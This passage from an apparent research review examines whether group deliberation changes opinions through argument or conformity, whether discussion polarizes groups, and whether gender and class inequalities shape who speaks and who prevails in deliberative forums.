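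The Tanzanian result is good evidence that learning facts doesn't by itself change people's opinions much. It also makes gains in knowledge weak evidence that knowledge caused a change of opinion, since here the same gains came with no change. Neither experiment isolates the effect of conversation among ordinary people, because the people who deliberated also questioned experts, whose answers might have persuaded them more than anything a neighbor said. The Tanzanian deliberators also spent two extra days on the subject, which gave them more time to think about it on their own. To separate these effects, researchers would need one group that heard the experts without discussion and another that held discussions without experts.

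### Reconsidering or drifting together

Even if discussion changes opinions, it may do so through conformity. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual measures of opinion change, the average and the spread, can look the same whether people reconsider an issue or drift toward the middle. They propose also looking at the order of opinions.

Suppose four people rate a proposal from 0 to 10 before and after a discussion, with two possible outcomes.

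| | Before | After: everyone drifts | After: some reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Chloe | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Dev | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Both outcomes consist of the numbers 3, 4, 6 and 7, so in both the average stays at 5 and the spread shrinks by the same amount. When everyone drifts, each person moves halfway to the average and keeps the same rank. In the last column, Ana has switched from opposing the proposal to supporting it, and Chloe has done the reverse.

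Kendall's tau is a number that captures this difference. Take every pair of people and check whether the one with the higher rating before the discussion still has the higher rating afterward. Then

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / number of pairs

A lower tau means more reshuffling. Four people make six pairs. When everyone drifts up by the same amount, or toward the middle in proportion to their distance from it, all six pairs keep their order and tau is 1. In the last column, Ana has overtaken both Ben and Chloe, which reverses two pairs and leaves four in order, so tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or about 0.33.

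Goyal and colleagues calculated tau for two online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta, one in 32 countries in 2022 and a smaller one in 2023. A randomly assigned control group answered both surveys without deliberating. Tau was lower among the deliberators than among the controls on 69 of 71 questions (97 percent) in 2022 and on 41 of 44 (93 percent) in 2023.

This difference is very consistent but not large. In 2022 the median tau was 0.25 for deliberators and 0.30 for controls, who only took a survey twice. That means about 38 percent of pairs switched order among deliberators and about 35 percent among controls. In 2023 the figures were about 34 and 31 percent. Most of the reshuffling would therefore have happened without deliberation, because people answer surveys inconsistently or reconsider on their own.

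The control groups also support a second skeptical argument, that surveying people twice changes their answers. Their opinions converged on nearly every question without any discussion, and researchers without a control group could easily have attributed this to deliberation. The problem varies by event, since the controls for America in One Room barely changed their answers. In each case, the solution is to compare deliberators with people who took the same surveys. The effects in the Meta forums remain after that comparison, though they are modest.

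Goyal and colleagues take reshuffling as a sign that participants engaged with the arguments. That goes a little too far, because they calculate tau across the whole sample while people deliberate in separate small groups. Suppose Ana is in a room of enthusiasts and Chloe is in a room of skeptics. If each gives in to her group, their views will swap places even if neither has considered any arguments. So although a low tau rules out everyone drifting toward the same average, it is compatible with conformity within each room.

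### Whether better arguments persuade more

To study the arguments more directly, Goyal and colleagues analyzed a third event, Shaping Our Future, which involved 38 American colleges and other post-secondary institutions in 2021. Its 617 participants met online in 116 small groups to discuss eight proposals, such as electing the president by national popular vote and giving every adult $1,000 a month. Language models scored 6,232 statements from the transcripts on whether the speaker supported the proposal, how well the speaker justified the point, and how new the point was to the discussion.

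Groups that voiced more support for a proposal also moved further toward it. On a scale from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favor), each extra point of average support was associated with a shift of 1.6 points on the 10-point opinion scale. The link was stronger in groups that justified their statements better. In groups whose average justification score was one point above the norm on a five-point scale, the expected shift per point of support rose from 1.6 to about 2.1. Novelty made no detectable difference.

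This fits the ideal fairly well, since support counted for more when it came with justification. But the result is a correlation, as Goyal and colleagues stress. The groups weren't randomly assigned to hear better or worse arguments, and the event had no control group. Participants might have changed their minds while reading the briefing and then spoken in favor of their new opinion. To test this, the researchers looked only at people who said nothing about a given proposal, an average of 28 percent of each group. The pattern held for them too, which makes it more likely that listening to others had an effect. But silent participants could still go along with the group's prevailing opinion, and the amount of support in a group predicted its shift even without especially good justification.

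The measure of justification also captures only whether a statement included examples or anecdotes, so a moving story could score higher than a tight logical argument. (A later section discusses the effects of personal stories.) The estimate for novelty is imprecise. The data are compatible with both no effect and one nearly as large as the effect of justification, so it is too early to tell facilitators that new information doesn't matter.

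Smaller studies also suggest that justification matters. Goyal and colleagues cite an analysis by Gerber and colleagues of 13 small groups at EuroPolis, a deliberative poll of citizens from across the European Union, in which statements backed by reasons produced more opinion change. They also cite research by the political scientist Michael Neblo on five groups, in which influence followed networks of respect rather than friendship. Respect is a better sign than friendship that reasons are changing minds, but people may respect a speaker for status as well as for good arguments.

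### What lasts after people go home

In July 2020, ten months after America in One Room, NORC surveyed the participants and the control group again. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a single score from liberal to conservative in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* Participants had moved much of the way back toward their original positions. The remaining change seemed to disappear when the researchers compared it with changes in the control group.

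Fishkin and colleagues argue that this does not undermine the forum as a way of consulting the public, because its purpose is to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh in their minds. Afterward, memories fade, and people go back to their usual friends and news sources in the middle of a bitter election campaign. This reply is reasonable if people were persuaded by arguments they later forgot. But opinions would also revert if people had been responding to the friendly atmosphere of the weekend, and the follow-up surveys don't show which happened. People can at least retain facts for a while, since Involve reports that participants in the Danish euro poll still had their new knowledge three months later.

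The lasting differences in the American study were in political engagement. A year after the event, participants were following the presidential campaign more closely than the control group. They had also become more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. By July 2020 more of them knew which party controlled each house of Congress, although they had not improved on this by the end of the weekend. Fishkin and colleagues infer that the event prompted participants to keep learning on their own, and call this a "civic awakening".

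In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in voting intentions by 28 percentage points among the participants, but by only 4 points in the control group. Some of this gap may reflect who came to Dallas rather than the effect of deliberation, because a model of Biden support built from the control group predicted most participants' choices well from what they had said before the event. The model underestimated his support mainly among people with moderate or slightly left-leaning views. The researchers estimated that changes in policy opinions over the weekend raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points overall, and by about 6 points in the moderate group.

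## Does group discussion push opinions to extremes?

Participants in America in One Room mostly moved away from the extremes over their weekend in Dallas. Many psychologists would have expected the opposite. Since at least the 1970s, they have found that groups that discuss an issue and make a joint recommendation usually recommend something more extreme than their members wanted beforehand. If all deliberation works this way, a forum exaggerates the opinions people bring to it, and its conclusions depend heavily on which way participants leaned at the start.

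### The law of group polarization

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought these findings into the debate about deliberative democracy. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (1999) called it "a striking empirical regularity" that deliberation tends to move groups, and the people in them, further in the direction they already favored. Opponents of the minimum wage, for instance, are likely to oppose it more strongly after talking to one another. Group polarization means that a single group becomes more extreme, whereas polarization in everyday use means that a society splits into hostile camps. Two groups that lean in opposite directions will still move apart if both become more extreme.

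One of the two parts of Sunstein's explanation is that like-minded groups share a lopsided pool of arguments. Suppose that five opponents of the minimum wage each know three arguments against it and one in favor, and that no two people know the same argument. After they share everything, each knows fifteen arguments against and five in favor, so the margin against has grown from two arguments to ten. They may all have reasoned sensibly from a biased sample of arguments. People also tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and a like-minded group has nobody to point this out.

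The other part of the explanation is social comparison. People want the rest of the group to think well of them, so once they hear where the others stand, some shift toward the dominant view and some go a little beyond it to seem especially committed. If most members try to be slightly more committed than average, the group's average position becomes more extreme.

These mechanisms violate different conditions of ideal deliberation. When the pool of arguments is lopsided, people still respond to arguments but lack adequate information. A balanced briefing could provide that information, but it would not stop people from wanting to impress each other. Sunstein also thought that polarization is stronger among people who feel solidarity with one another, so strangers at a one-off meeting may polarize less than members of a party or a church.

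Discussion can shift judgments even when a group has no political leaning. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) found that mock juries awarded higher damages than their median member had favored before the discussion.

### Boulder and Colorado Springs

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested the law of group polarization on 63 people from Colorado. Some groups came from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and others from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Each group discussed civil unions for same-sex couples, affirmative action and global warming. The people from Boulder became more liberal on every issue and the people from Colorado Springs became more conservative, which widened the gap between them.

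The groups had no balanced briefing, discussion rules or moderator. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when like-minded people talk among themselves, but weaker evidence about mini-publics, which normally supply all three and bring together people who disagree. In 2010 the researchers acknowledged that outside administrators or independent information might dampen the effect. Sunstein (2000) had already conceded that groups in Fishkin's deliberative polls do not systematically polarize, and attributed this to the polls' distinctive setting and materials.

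### Twenty-one deliberative polls

Luskin and colleagues tested the law on a much larger scale. They used data from 21 deliberative polls: eleven in the United States, five in Britain, two across the European Union, and one each in Australia, Bulgaria and China. The 5,736 participants had deliberated in 372 small groups on 139 issues. The researchers treated each group's change of opinion on each issue as one case, which gave them 2,601 "group-issue pairs".

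The researchers looked for three changes that critics of deliberation fear. Homogenization is a fall in the spread of opinions within a group. Polarization is movement of the group's average toward the extreme it already leaned to. Domination is movement of the average toward the initial opinion of the group's socially advantaged members, defined as men, people with above-median education or income, or people with all three advantages. Domination refers only to the result, so a group in which men talk the whole time scores zero if its average doesn't change.

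With attitudes on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor), let m₁ and m₂ be the group's average before and after the discussion. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations, which measure how far opinions typically lie from the average. Then

homogenization = s₁ − s₂

polarization = (m₂ − m₁) × S, where S is 1 if m₁ is above 0.5 and −1 if it is below

domination = (m₂ − m₁) × R, where R is 1 if the advantaged members' initial average is above m₁ and −1 if it is below

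In a hypothetical group, two women start at 1.0 and 0.8, and two men start at 0.6 and 0.4. After the discussion, both women are at 0.9 and both men are at 0.7. The standard deviation has fallen from about 0.22 to 0.10, so homogenization is 0.12. The average has risen from 0.7 to 0.8, away from the midpoint, so polarization is 0.1. The men, who are the advantaged members, began below the group's average, and the group moved up, away from them, so domination by gender is −0.1.

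The averages across all the real groups were very small.

| Measure | Average | Share of pairs with a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination, by type of advantage | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

Luskin and colleagues show how small these figures are by imagining a group of 20 people with a moderate spread of opinion. If one person near each end of the scale moves 0.1 toward the average and nobody else moves, homogenization is already 0.015. If five of the 20 move 0.1 toward the midpoint, polarization is −0.025.

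The average participant's attitude changed by 0.203, or about a fifth of the scale. Advantaged and disadvantaged members tended to move toward each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further when members were compared separately by gender, education and income.

### What near-zero averages can show

Luskin and colleagues infer that participants were mostly weighing the merits of the policies. They argue that social pressure should consistently push groups toward agreement, toward the extremes and toward the views of advantaged members. Good arguments have no such consistent effect, because people's initial opinions can be either too extreme or too moderate. People who have heard only one side may start out too extreme, and better information will moderate them. Others may start near the midpoint because they have never thought about the issue, and then find reasons to take a side. If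 both kinds of error are about equally common, about half the groups should polarize and half should moderate, which is roughly what happened.

The inference depends on the two kinds of error being about equally common, which the researchers call the safest guess without evidence for either side. They can't check this because it concerns the distance between people's initial opinions and their full-consideration attitudes, which nobody can observe. The same results could arise without any weighing of merits. If each group follows its most confident member, and half of those members happen to be extreme and half moderate, average polarization will be close to zero.

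The figure of −0.022 is what remains after polarization and moderation mostly cancel out. On a typical issue, participants' average opinion moved by 0.092 in one direction or the other. Any movement in a group's average counts as either polarization or moderation, so many groups must have polarized or moderated a fair amount.

The homogenization result is the study's best evidence against widespread conformity. A speaker who won over the whole room would shrink the spread of opinions whichever way the speaker leaned, but the spread barely shrank. Some conformity could still be hidden if good arguments were pushing opinions apart at the same time.

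The slight moderation deserves less weight, because the formulas compare each group only with its own earlier answers. If careless answers to the first survey happen to push a group's average away from the midpoint, the average will tend to move back in the second survey, and the formulas will count that as moderation. In the online polls that Stanford ran with Meta, opinions converged even among people who did nothing but take the survey twice, so a comparison with such people might have changed the result.

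Fishkin, who invented deliberative polling, is one of the study's four researchers, so similar tests by people with less at stake would be useful. The same concern applies to Sunstein, who helped run the experiment that supported his own law of group polarization. The study by Fishkin and his colleagues is strong evidence that discussion doesn't inevitably push groups to extremes, but much weaker evidence that their opinions improved.

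### Like-minded groups with a moderator

The Colorado groups and the deliberative polls differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which differences mattered. A 2012 experiment in the Turku region of Finland varied only whether people discussed immigration in like-minded or mixed groups. Researchers mailed a survey about immigration to 12,000 adults and scored each reply from 0 (most restrictive) to 14 (most permissive). They excluded people with moderate views and invited supporters and opponents of immigration to a day of discussion. They randomly assigned the 207 people who came to like-minded groups or to mixed groups of four supporters and four opponents. Every group had a trained moderator, a short factual briefing, and written instructions to justify their opinions and respect those of others.

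Opponents in mixed groups became much more permissive, with their average rising from 4.33 to 6.12. Opponents in like-minded groups also became more permissive, by 0.67 points, although Sunstein's law predicts that they should have become less permissive. Supporters in mixed groups hardly changed, and supporters in like-minded groups became slightly more permissive still.

The researchers concluded that deliberative norms can prevent the harm that like-minded discussion otherwise does. The results from their control group weaken this conclusion. Opponents who only filled in the surveys also became more permissive, by 0.49 points, so a day of discussion with fellow opponents added only about 0.2 points. Supporters in the control group became 0.51 points less permissive, while those in like-minded groups became more permissive. Compared with the controls, like-minded supporters therefore polarized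 by more than half a point, as Sunstein would predict, and only the opponents moved in the direction contrary to his law.

Opponents may also have felt uncomfortable expressing anti-immigrant views on a university campus. But their survey answers were anonymous, and those in like-minded groups continued to become more permissive over the next three weeks. A more serious problem is that only 86 of the 183 invited opponents turned up, and those who stayed away held stronger views.

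The briefing doesn't seem to have caused the changes. The share of immigration questions that participants answered correctly rose from 43 to 63 percent, with similar gains in like-minded and mixed groups. But opponents who learned a lot changed their opinions no more than those who learned little. Learning mattered only among supporters in like-minded groups, where those who learned little became more extreme. This fits Sunstein's suggestion that polarization and factual error go together.

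Since every group had rules and a moderator, the experiment can't show how much these contributed. They might matter because, as *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* points out, people in like-minded groups have little reason to examine information critically when everyone seems to agree with it. A moderator who asks for justifications gives them a reason. Another Finnish experiment directly tested the effect of rules and moderation. Researchers divided 187 Finnish speakers into camps by their opinion of the status of Swedish in Finland. Within each camp, some groups had a facilitator and discussion rules and others had neither. The groups without them tended to polarize, and the rules and facilitation helped prevent this.

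### Tables that leaned left or right by chance

Mini-publics usually assign people to small groups at random, which still leaves some groups more one-sided than others. On June 26, 2010, the nonprofit AmericaSpeaks held town halls in 19 American cities on how to reduce the federal budget deficit. Nearly 3,000 people sat at tables of about ten, with a moderator and balanced reading material. Because the organizers assigned seats by lottery within each city, researchers could measure how tablemates' politics affected a person's opinions on six proposals, such as raising taxes on the rich and cutting defense spending.

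Liberals, moderates and conservatives all became more conservative at more conservative tables and more liberal at more liberal ones. The researchers argued that this was persuasion, not polarization, because conservatives were not swayed more than others by conservative company, nor liberals by liberal company. The same pattern appeared at a 2007 event on health care in California.

Their standard for polarization is stricter than Sunstein's. A conservative who moves right at a conservative table has moved in the direction the group already leaned, even if the moderates at that table moved just as far. Testing Sunstein's law would require knowing whether the average opinion at such tables moved right, which the researchers' test was not designed to measure. The results also don't rule out conformity. The researchers doubt it played a part because participants completed the final survey in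 private, but people can absorb the majority's view without wanting to please anyone.

Changes that went against people's politics are better evidence of persuasion. Among participants who found the discussion informative, liberals tended to move toward cutting social programs and entitlements, while conservatives tended to move toward taxing the rich. These shifts are hard to explain as partisans pushing each other to extremes, although the finding relies on participants' own judgment of how informative the discussion was.

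### Eighty studies compared

*Deliberation and polarization* (Caluwaerts et al., 2023) provides the broadest evidence on which conditions matter, reviewing 80 studies published between 1966 and 2022. Discussion increased polarization in 29 studies and reduced it in 31, and the rest found no clear effect. The results depended a good deal on how the researchers set up the discussion.

| Type of discussion | Polarization increased | Polarization decreased |
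|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups (11 studies) | 64% | 27% |
| Mixed groups (42) | 26% | 55% |
| With a facilitator (46) | 24% | 52% |
| Without a facilitator (25) | 56% | 16% |
| Face to face (51) | 31% | 41% |
| Online (14) | 43% | 36% |

This agrees with the individual experiments, but the percentages count studies and don't measure the size of the effects. The features also tend to occur together. Political scientists usually study mixed groups with facilitators and briefings, while social psychologists often give small groups a puzzle to solve in a brief session. About 59 percent of the studies in political science journals found that discussion reduced polarization, compared with about 16 percent of those in social psychology journals. Caluwaerts and colleagues suggest that differences in design may explain this gap. They also warn that each discipline may prefer to publish what it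 expects to find, and that facilitators may reveal to participants what results the researchers hope for.

The reviewers also separated polarization of opinions from polarization of feelings, meaning growing dislike between opposing groups. Of the 53 studies of opinions, 42 percent found an increase and 34 percent a decrease. Of the 24 studies of feelings, 25 percent found an increase and 54 percent a decrease. Discussion seems to be better at making opponents like each other, as the two parties did more after America in One Room, than at moderating their opinions. Researchers studying opinions used "polarization" for different changes, which can occur separately. In about half of the studies, they looked for a group moving toward one extreme, as Sunstein did, and in many of the others, for a group splitting into opposing camps.

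Luskin and colleagues think that deliberative polls avoid polarization partly because they involve no group decision and organizers discourage even shows of hands. Someone who has publicly backed a policy may find it harder to reconsider. Their explanation is plausible, but as they acknowledge, there is little systematic evidence about the effects of individual design features.

### When polarization is not a distortion

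Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, dispute the assumption, common in this research, that moderation is a good sign and polarization a bad one. In a Finnish deliberation on immigration, they found that participants who became more extreme did not differ in social background, thinking or emotions from those who became more moderate. They add that some theorists see polarization as a possible sign that people understand better what they want. For example, a person who had never thought about a policy might place herself near the midpoint, then learn that it would eliminate her job. She would have good reason to move to an extreme, and so would a whole group in her position.

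Researchers can't tell from the direction of an opinion change whether it was a distortion, so they have to find out what caused it. Lindell reports that in the Finnish deliberation, one important factor behind shifts against immigration was the small number of immigrants in the discussion groups. Those shifts are hard to defend as people discovering what they really wanted, because they depended partly on who took part.

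## Who speaks, and whose views prevail?

Besides who takes part, a forum's conclusions may depend on which participants do most of the talking and which ones the others take seriously.

*Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality* (Siu, 2017) sets out critics' doubts that real meetings can give everyone the equal standing that the ideal requires. The critical theorist Nancy Fraser doubted that people who are unequal outside a meeting can talk "as if" they were equals inside it. The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that discussions reward assertive speech over tentative or conciliatory speech, and that this usually favors men. Others worry that because time is short, the people who speak most and express themselves best will persuade the rest.

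### Four kinds of equality

Critics and defenders often disagree because they measure different things. Equality in a forum could mean any of the following:

- Being in the room: people from every social group attend.
- Speaking time: they talk about as much as one another.
- Being heeded: others consider what they say, reply to it and take up the topics they raise.
- Effect on the outcome: the group's conclusions move toward their views about as often as toward anyone else's.

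A person's share of speaking time in a forum may not match their influence. Suppose a cleaner on a panel about bus fares speaks for as long as anyone else, but the others wait politely for her to finish and then go back to what the lawyer said. A company director on the same panel might say two sentences all morning and still get his way because everyone is trying to please him. Siu similarly says that the most powerful person in a meeting often speaks least.

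Researchers therefore have to choose a measure. Myers and Mendelberg (2013), in *Political Deliberation*, compare two: the ratio of women's speaking time to men's, and whether a piece of information has the same influence no matter who raises it. The second is closer to the ideal that only arguments should count, but it's much harder to measure.

Gerber's (2013) doctoral thesis, *Examining the 'Gold Standard'*, points out that research on deliberative polls had mostly looked at who attended and whose opinions prevailed, and had neglected what happened in between. People can think seriously about an argument and still reject it, so an unchanged opinion doesn't show that they ignored the speaker. It is also odd to demand that participants affect the outcome equally, since in ideal deliberation the better arguments should prevail, and on a given issue these may come mostly from one social group.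 It is more worrying if the same group prevails on issue after issue.

### Men and women in groups of five

The best experimental evidence on gender comes from Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*. They recruited 470 students and local residents at two sites in the United States and put them into 94 groups of five. They randomly assigned how many women each group had, from none to five, and whether it had to decide unanimously or by majority.

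Participants knew they would later earn money from a task, which turned out to be correcting spelling mistakes. Before the task, each group had to choose the "most just" way to share its earnings, such as letting everyone keep their own, guaranteeing a minimum income, or dividing the total equally. The groups talked for 25 minutes on average, without a moderator, and voted by secret ballot. The researchers recorded each person on a separate audio track so they could measure exactly how long everyone spoke.

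If all five members speak equally, each takes up 20 percent of the conversation. The table gives the actual average shares in the mixed groups. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap between men and women.

| Women in the group | Unanimity: average woman / average man | Majority rule: average woman / average man |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9% / 20.5% | 13.0% / 21.8% * |
| 2 | 17.6% / 21.6% | 16.6% / 22.2% * |
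| 3 | 17.3% / 24.0% * | 16.3% / 25.5% * |
| 4 | 17.8% / 28.9% * | 20.4% / 18.3% |

Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke about 60 percent as much as the average man in her group, and women spoke as much as men only when they outnumbered them four to one. Under unanimity, the gap was smallest when there were few women and largest when there were many.

Karpowitz and colleagues argue that unanimity protects any minority, because a group that needs every vote has to hear everyone out. A lone woman therefore speaks more than she would under majority rule, and her share of the conversation comes close to equal. A lone man also speaks more, going from a nearly equal share to 29 percent. Under majority rule, numbers matter more, so women gain as their number grows.

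This explanation doesn't fit the majority-rule groups with three women, where men still spoke far more. The researchers suggest that women may need a large majority to overcome their disadvantage, or that this result is just noise. Each figure for a mixed group comes from only six to ten groups, so noise is quite possible, and the overall pattern is more reliable than any single row. The tests were also one-tailed, which makes it easier to find a gap in the direction the researchers expected.

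Women still spoke less when the researchers accounted for participants' initial views on redistribution, including whether they agreed with most of their group. This suggests that the gap didn't arise simply because women held different views or because someone else had already made their point.

After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person in the group, and members who had talked more got more votes. Where women were in the minority, a woman came first, alone or tied, in 25 percent of groups under unanimity and 13 percent under majority rule. Under majority rule, the only woman in a group never came first. Where women were in the majority, a woman came first in 53 percent of groups under unanimity and 73 percent under majority rule. Women made up 60 to 80 percent of those groups, so even 73 percent is no more than their share. The researchers estimate that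 speaking time accounts for 59 percent of the combined effect of group composition and decision rule on the gender gap in influence.

Interruptions may be part of the reason. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant report that when women were few and the group decided by majority rule, the hostile interruptions they received outweighed the supportive ones. These women then lost influence in other people's eyes and in their own. Supportive interruptions outweighed hostile ones under unanimity or when there were many women, so interruptions can't easily explain why women spoke so much less than a lone man under unanimity.

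The votes for most influential member measure perceived influence, which is fairly close to being heeded, but they don't show who affected the outcome. Karpowitz and colleagues deliberately did not study whose preferences won. A group could have named a man its most influential member and then chosen the rule the women had wanted.

### Women in Irish and Indian assemblies

The experiment involved only non-Hispanic white Americans who met once, without a moderator. Ireland's Convention on the Constitution, by contrast, met from 2012 to 2014 and brought randomly selected citizens together with politicians to recommend constitutional changes. Its organizers knew about the gender gap in other forums and designed the meetings to include women.

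They seem to have succeeded, at least at the small tables. *Women's voices in a deliberative assembly* (2021) reports that women took part more than men in the small-group sessions, which had facilitators. Neither the topic nor the number of women at the table affected how much women took part, although the number had mattered a great deal in the groups of five. Facilitation is the obvious explanation, but the Convention also lasted much longer, and some of its members were politicians, who are used to speaking in public. The finding is about participation and doesn't show whether the women had as much influence as the men.

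The Indian constitution requires village assemblies, called gram sabhas, where people challenge elected officials, demand transparency and explain what their village needs. In *Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World*, Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy (2019) used language-processing software to analyze transcripts of these meetings in South India. They found that women were less likely than men to speak, to set the agenda or to get a relevant response from officials.

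These disadvantages don't necessarily disappear together. In *Unheard Voices*, Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy compared assemblies in rural Tamil Nadu villages that had a program called the Pudhu Vaazhvu Project with assemblies in similar villages that did not. With the program, more women attended, and they were more likely to speak and held the floor for longer. But the researchers found no evidence that these women were more likely to steer the conversation or to get a relevant reply from an official.

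This is the clearest case of some kinds of equality improving without another. Of the four kinds, the program improved the first two, attendance and speaking time, but had no detectable effect on the third. Speaking time alone would have made the program look like a success. The comparison is weaker than a randomized experiment, since villages with the program may have differed from the others in ways that the matching missed.

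### Class and skill at EuroPolis

People who get a chance to speak may still differ in how well they can use it. *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)* (Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2016) studied this at the EU-wide deliberative poll in Brussels in May 2009. For three days, 348 people met in 25 small groups with trained facilitators and simultaneous translation. The researchers used an updated version of the DQI to code 944 speeches about migration from 13 of these groups.

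Researchers checked whether each participant had met six standards at least once: giving a sophisticated justification, appealing to the common good, showing respect for migrants and for other people's arguments, telling a story, and asking a question. People who met the harder standards also tended to meet the easier ones, so the researchers combined all six into one score for deliberative ability. The average participant had a 70 percent chance of telling a story but only a 37 percent chance of giving a sophisticated justification. One in ten participants met all six standards.

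Men and women scored about the same. So did people with more and less education, although the survey recorded only the age at which they finished it, which doesn't properly distinguish graduates from others. Participants who called themselves working class scored about half a standard deviation lower than the rest. This gap appeared among Southern, Central and Eastern Europeans, but there was no sign of it among Western Europeans. No working-class participant from Central and Eastern Europe gave a sophisticated justification during the discussion.

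Working-class people in these regions may have a different way of arguing, or they may have had less experience with European affairs. Gerber and colleagues consider both explanations but lean toward inexperience, because the gap was larger for Central and Eastern Europe, which had joined the EU more recently than Spain and Portugal. Poor translation doesn't seem to be the cause, since accounting for translated speeches did not change the results. But the analysis covers only 163 people, and dividing them by class and region leaves small groups.

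The score also reflects more than skill. It records each person's best performance, so people who speak more often have more chances to meet a standard. In her thesis, Gerber reports that people with higher scores did speak more often and for longer. People with low scores were somewhat more likely to agree that they had kept thoughts to themselves for fear of how others would react, so some of them may have been able to argue well but reluctant to try.

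Less skilled participants do not appear to have simply adopted the views of more skilled ones, though the evidence comes from tiny samples. The thesis compares the 18 highest scorers on skill with the 18 lowest, one of whom gave incomplete answers. On a scale from 0 (send irregular immigrants home) to 10 (legalize their status), the more skilled began at 6.1 and the less skilled at 5.9. By the end, the more skilled had risen to 6.8 and the less skilled had fallen to 4.8. On whether the EU or national governments should decide immigration policy, the less skilled did move closer to the more skilled.

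### Whether privileged participants get their way

Siu tested the effect of privilege on a larger scale, using five American deliberative polls held between 2002 and 2005 with 1,474 participants in 99 small groups. One poll was held face to face and the other four online, by voice only.

Men and women did not differ significantly in speaking time, word count or number of statements. People with higher incomes spoke for longer but less often. Contrary to the critics' prediction, the biggest difference favored nonwhite participants, who spoke for 20 minutes each on average in a poll on health care and education, compared with 13 for white participants.

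Siu then checked how often small groups moved toward the average initial opinion of their more privileged members. If privilege made no difference, this should happen about half the time. The figures were 51.5 percent for men, 54.2 percent for people with a college degree, 52.6 percent for people with higher incomes and 48.4 percent for white people. These results are consistent with the domination scores from 21 deliberative polls, which were close to zero.

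Some people might persuade others just by talking a lot, whatever their background. To test this, Siu calculated each group's average initial opinion, giving extra weight to people who spoke more, and checked whether this average predicted how individuals' opinions changed. None of the five estimates was statistically significant, and three were in the opposite direction from what the hypothesis predicts.

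Some of this evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. The transcripts of three polls did not identify individual speakers, so the test of talkativeness uses only two polls, and the finding about income and speaking time comes from just one. Finding no effect in two polls does not show that there is none. The averages also hide some variation. In one poll, 71 percent of the groups moved toward the opinions of the more educated. The more educated members could have dominated those groups, or they may have known more about the subject and had better arguments.

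Siu also found that groups with more highly educated members gave fewer reasons for their opinions, and groups with more white members tended to give fewer too. Siu suggests that high-status people may feel less need to justify themselves. This seems to conflict with the EuroPolis results, but the studies measured different things. Siu compared whole groups, so we can't tell which members gave the reasons, while Gerber and colleagues scored individuals and used a stricter standard for justification.

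The critics are right that people with less status often speak less and seem less influential when nobody manages the discussion. Their broader claim, that articulate and privileged people will therefore decide the outcome, has not held up well in deliberative polls. But Siu's results don't show whether participants listened to one another equally. The averages could look much the same if educated members ignored everyone else and changed their minds because of the briefing materials.

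### What narrows the gaps

Siu thinks trained moderators may be the most important safeguard in deliberative polls. They invite everyone to give an opinion, encourage quiet people to speak and keep the tone courteous. The Irish results also suggest that facilitation helps. But every group in Siu's study had a moderator, so the study can't show how much difference moderators made. Karpowitz and colleagues warn that many moderators try to bring out a range of views rather than give people equal time, and tend not to think about gender. Such a moderator could be satisfied with a discussion of a new road in which three talkative men made all the arguments.

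A speaking queue lets people take a turn without interrupting anyone. In the online polls, participants could see who was waiting, and the moderator could mute a speaker or move someone up the queue. Software can apply rules like these without a human moderator, for instance by limiting how long each turn lasts and prompting people who have been quiet. This would make it much cheaper to run many small groups at once.

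Online groups can still have many silent members. In the American college discussions that Goyal and colleagues analyzed, silent members' opinions shifted in line with the support others voiced, so it matters who speaks even when everyone votes privately. An automated moderator could get some silent members to speak, but the Tamil Nadu program is a reason to doubt that extra speaking time alone would make others heed them.

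Organizers can also change the mix of people at each table and the decision rule. Karpowitz and colleagues recommend unanimity when women are outnumbered and majority rule when they form a large majority. Their advice is hard to apply in a forum that mirrors the population. If an assembly of 50 women and 50 men fills ten tables with four women and one man each, that leaves 10 women and 40 men for the other ten tables. Some women would gain at the expense of others unless the two sets of tables used different decision rules. The experiment also had no evenly balanced groups, which a lottery tends to produce. Unanimity gives a minority more time to speak, but it may also put more pressure on them to give in.

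Another option is to let disadvantaged people meet separately first. Women in the experiment spoke for longer in all-female groups than in mixed groups where they were the majority, while men gained no clear benefit from all-male groups. Gerber suggests a learning phase before the main deliberation, in which less experienced participants could practice making their case. Such a phase might have helped the working-class participants at EuroPolis. A like-minded group may polarize before it meets anyone else, though the Finnish experiments suggest that a facilitator and discussion rules can reduce this risk.

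All these remedies mainly help people speak, but the Indian evidence suggests that it also matters who is listening. Some villages must reserve the presidency of the village council for a woman, and Parthasarathy and colleagues found that female citizens were more likely to be heard in those villages' assemblies. Organizers of mini-publics could likewise pay more attention to who chairs the meeting and who answers questions.

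## Does pressure to agree produce false consensus?

Requiring unanimity can help outnumbered members be heard, as it did for the lone women in the groups of five that Karpowitz and colleagues studied. But it also gives everyone else a reason to pressure holdouts. If one gives in without being persuaded, the group has reached a false consensus, in which members publicly agree on something that some of them privately reject.

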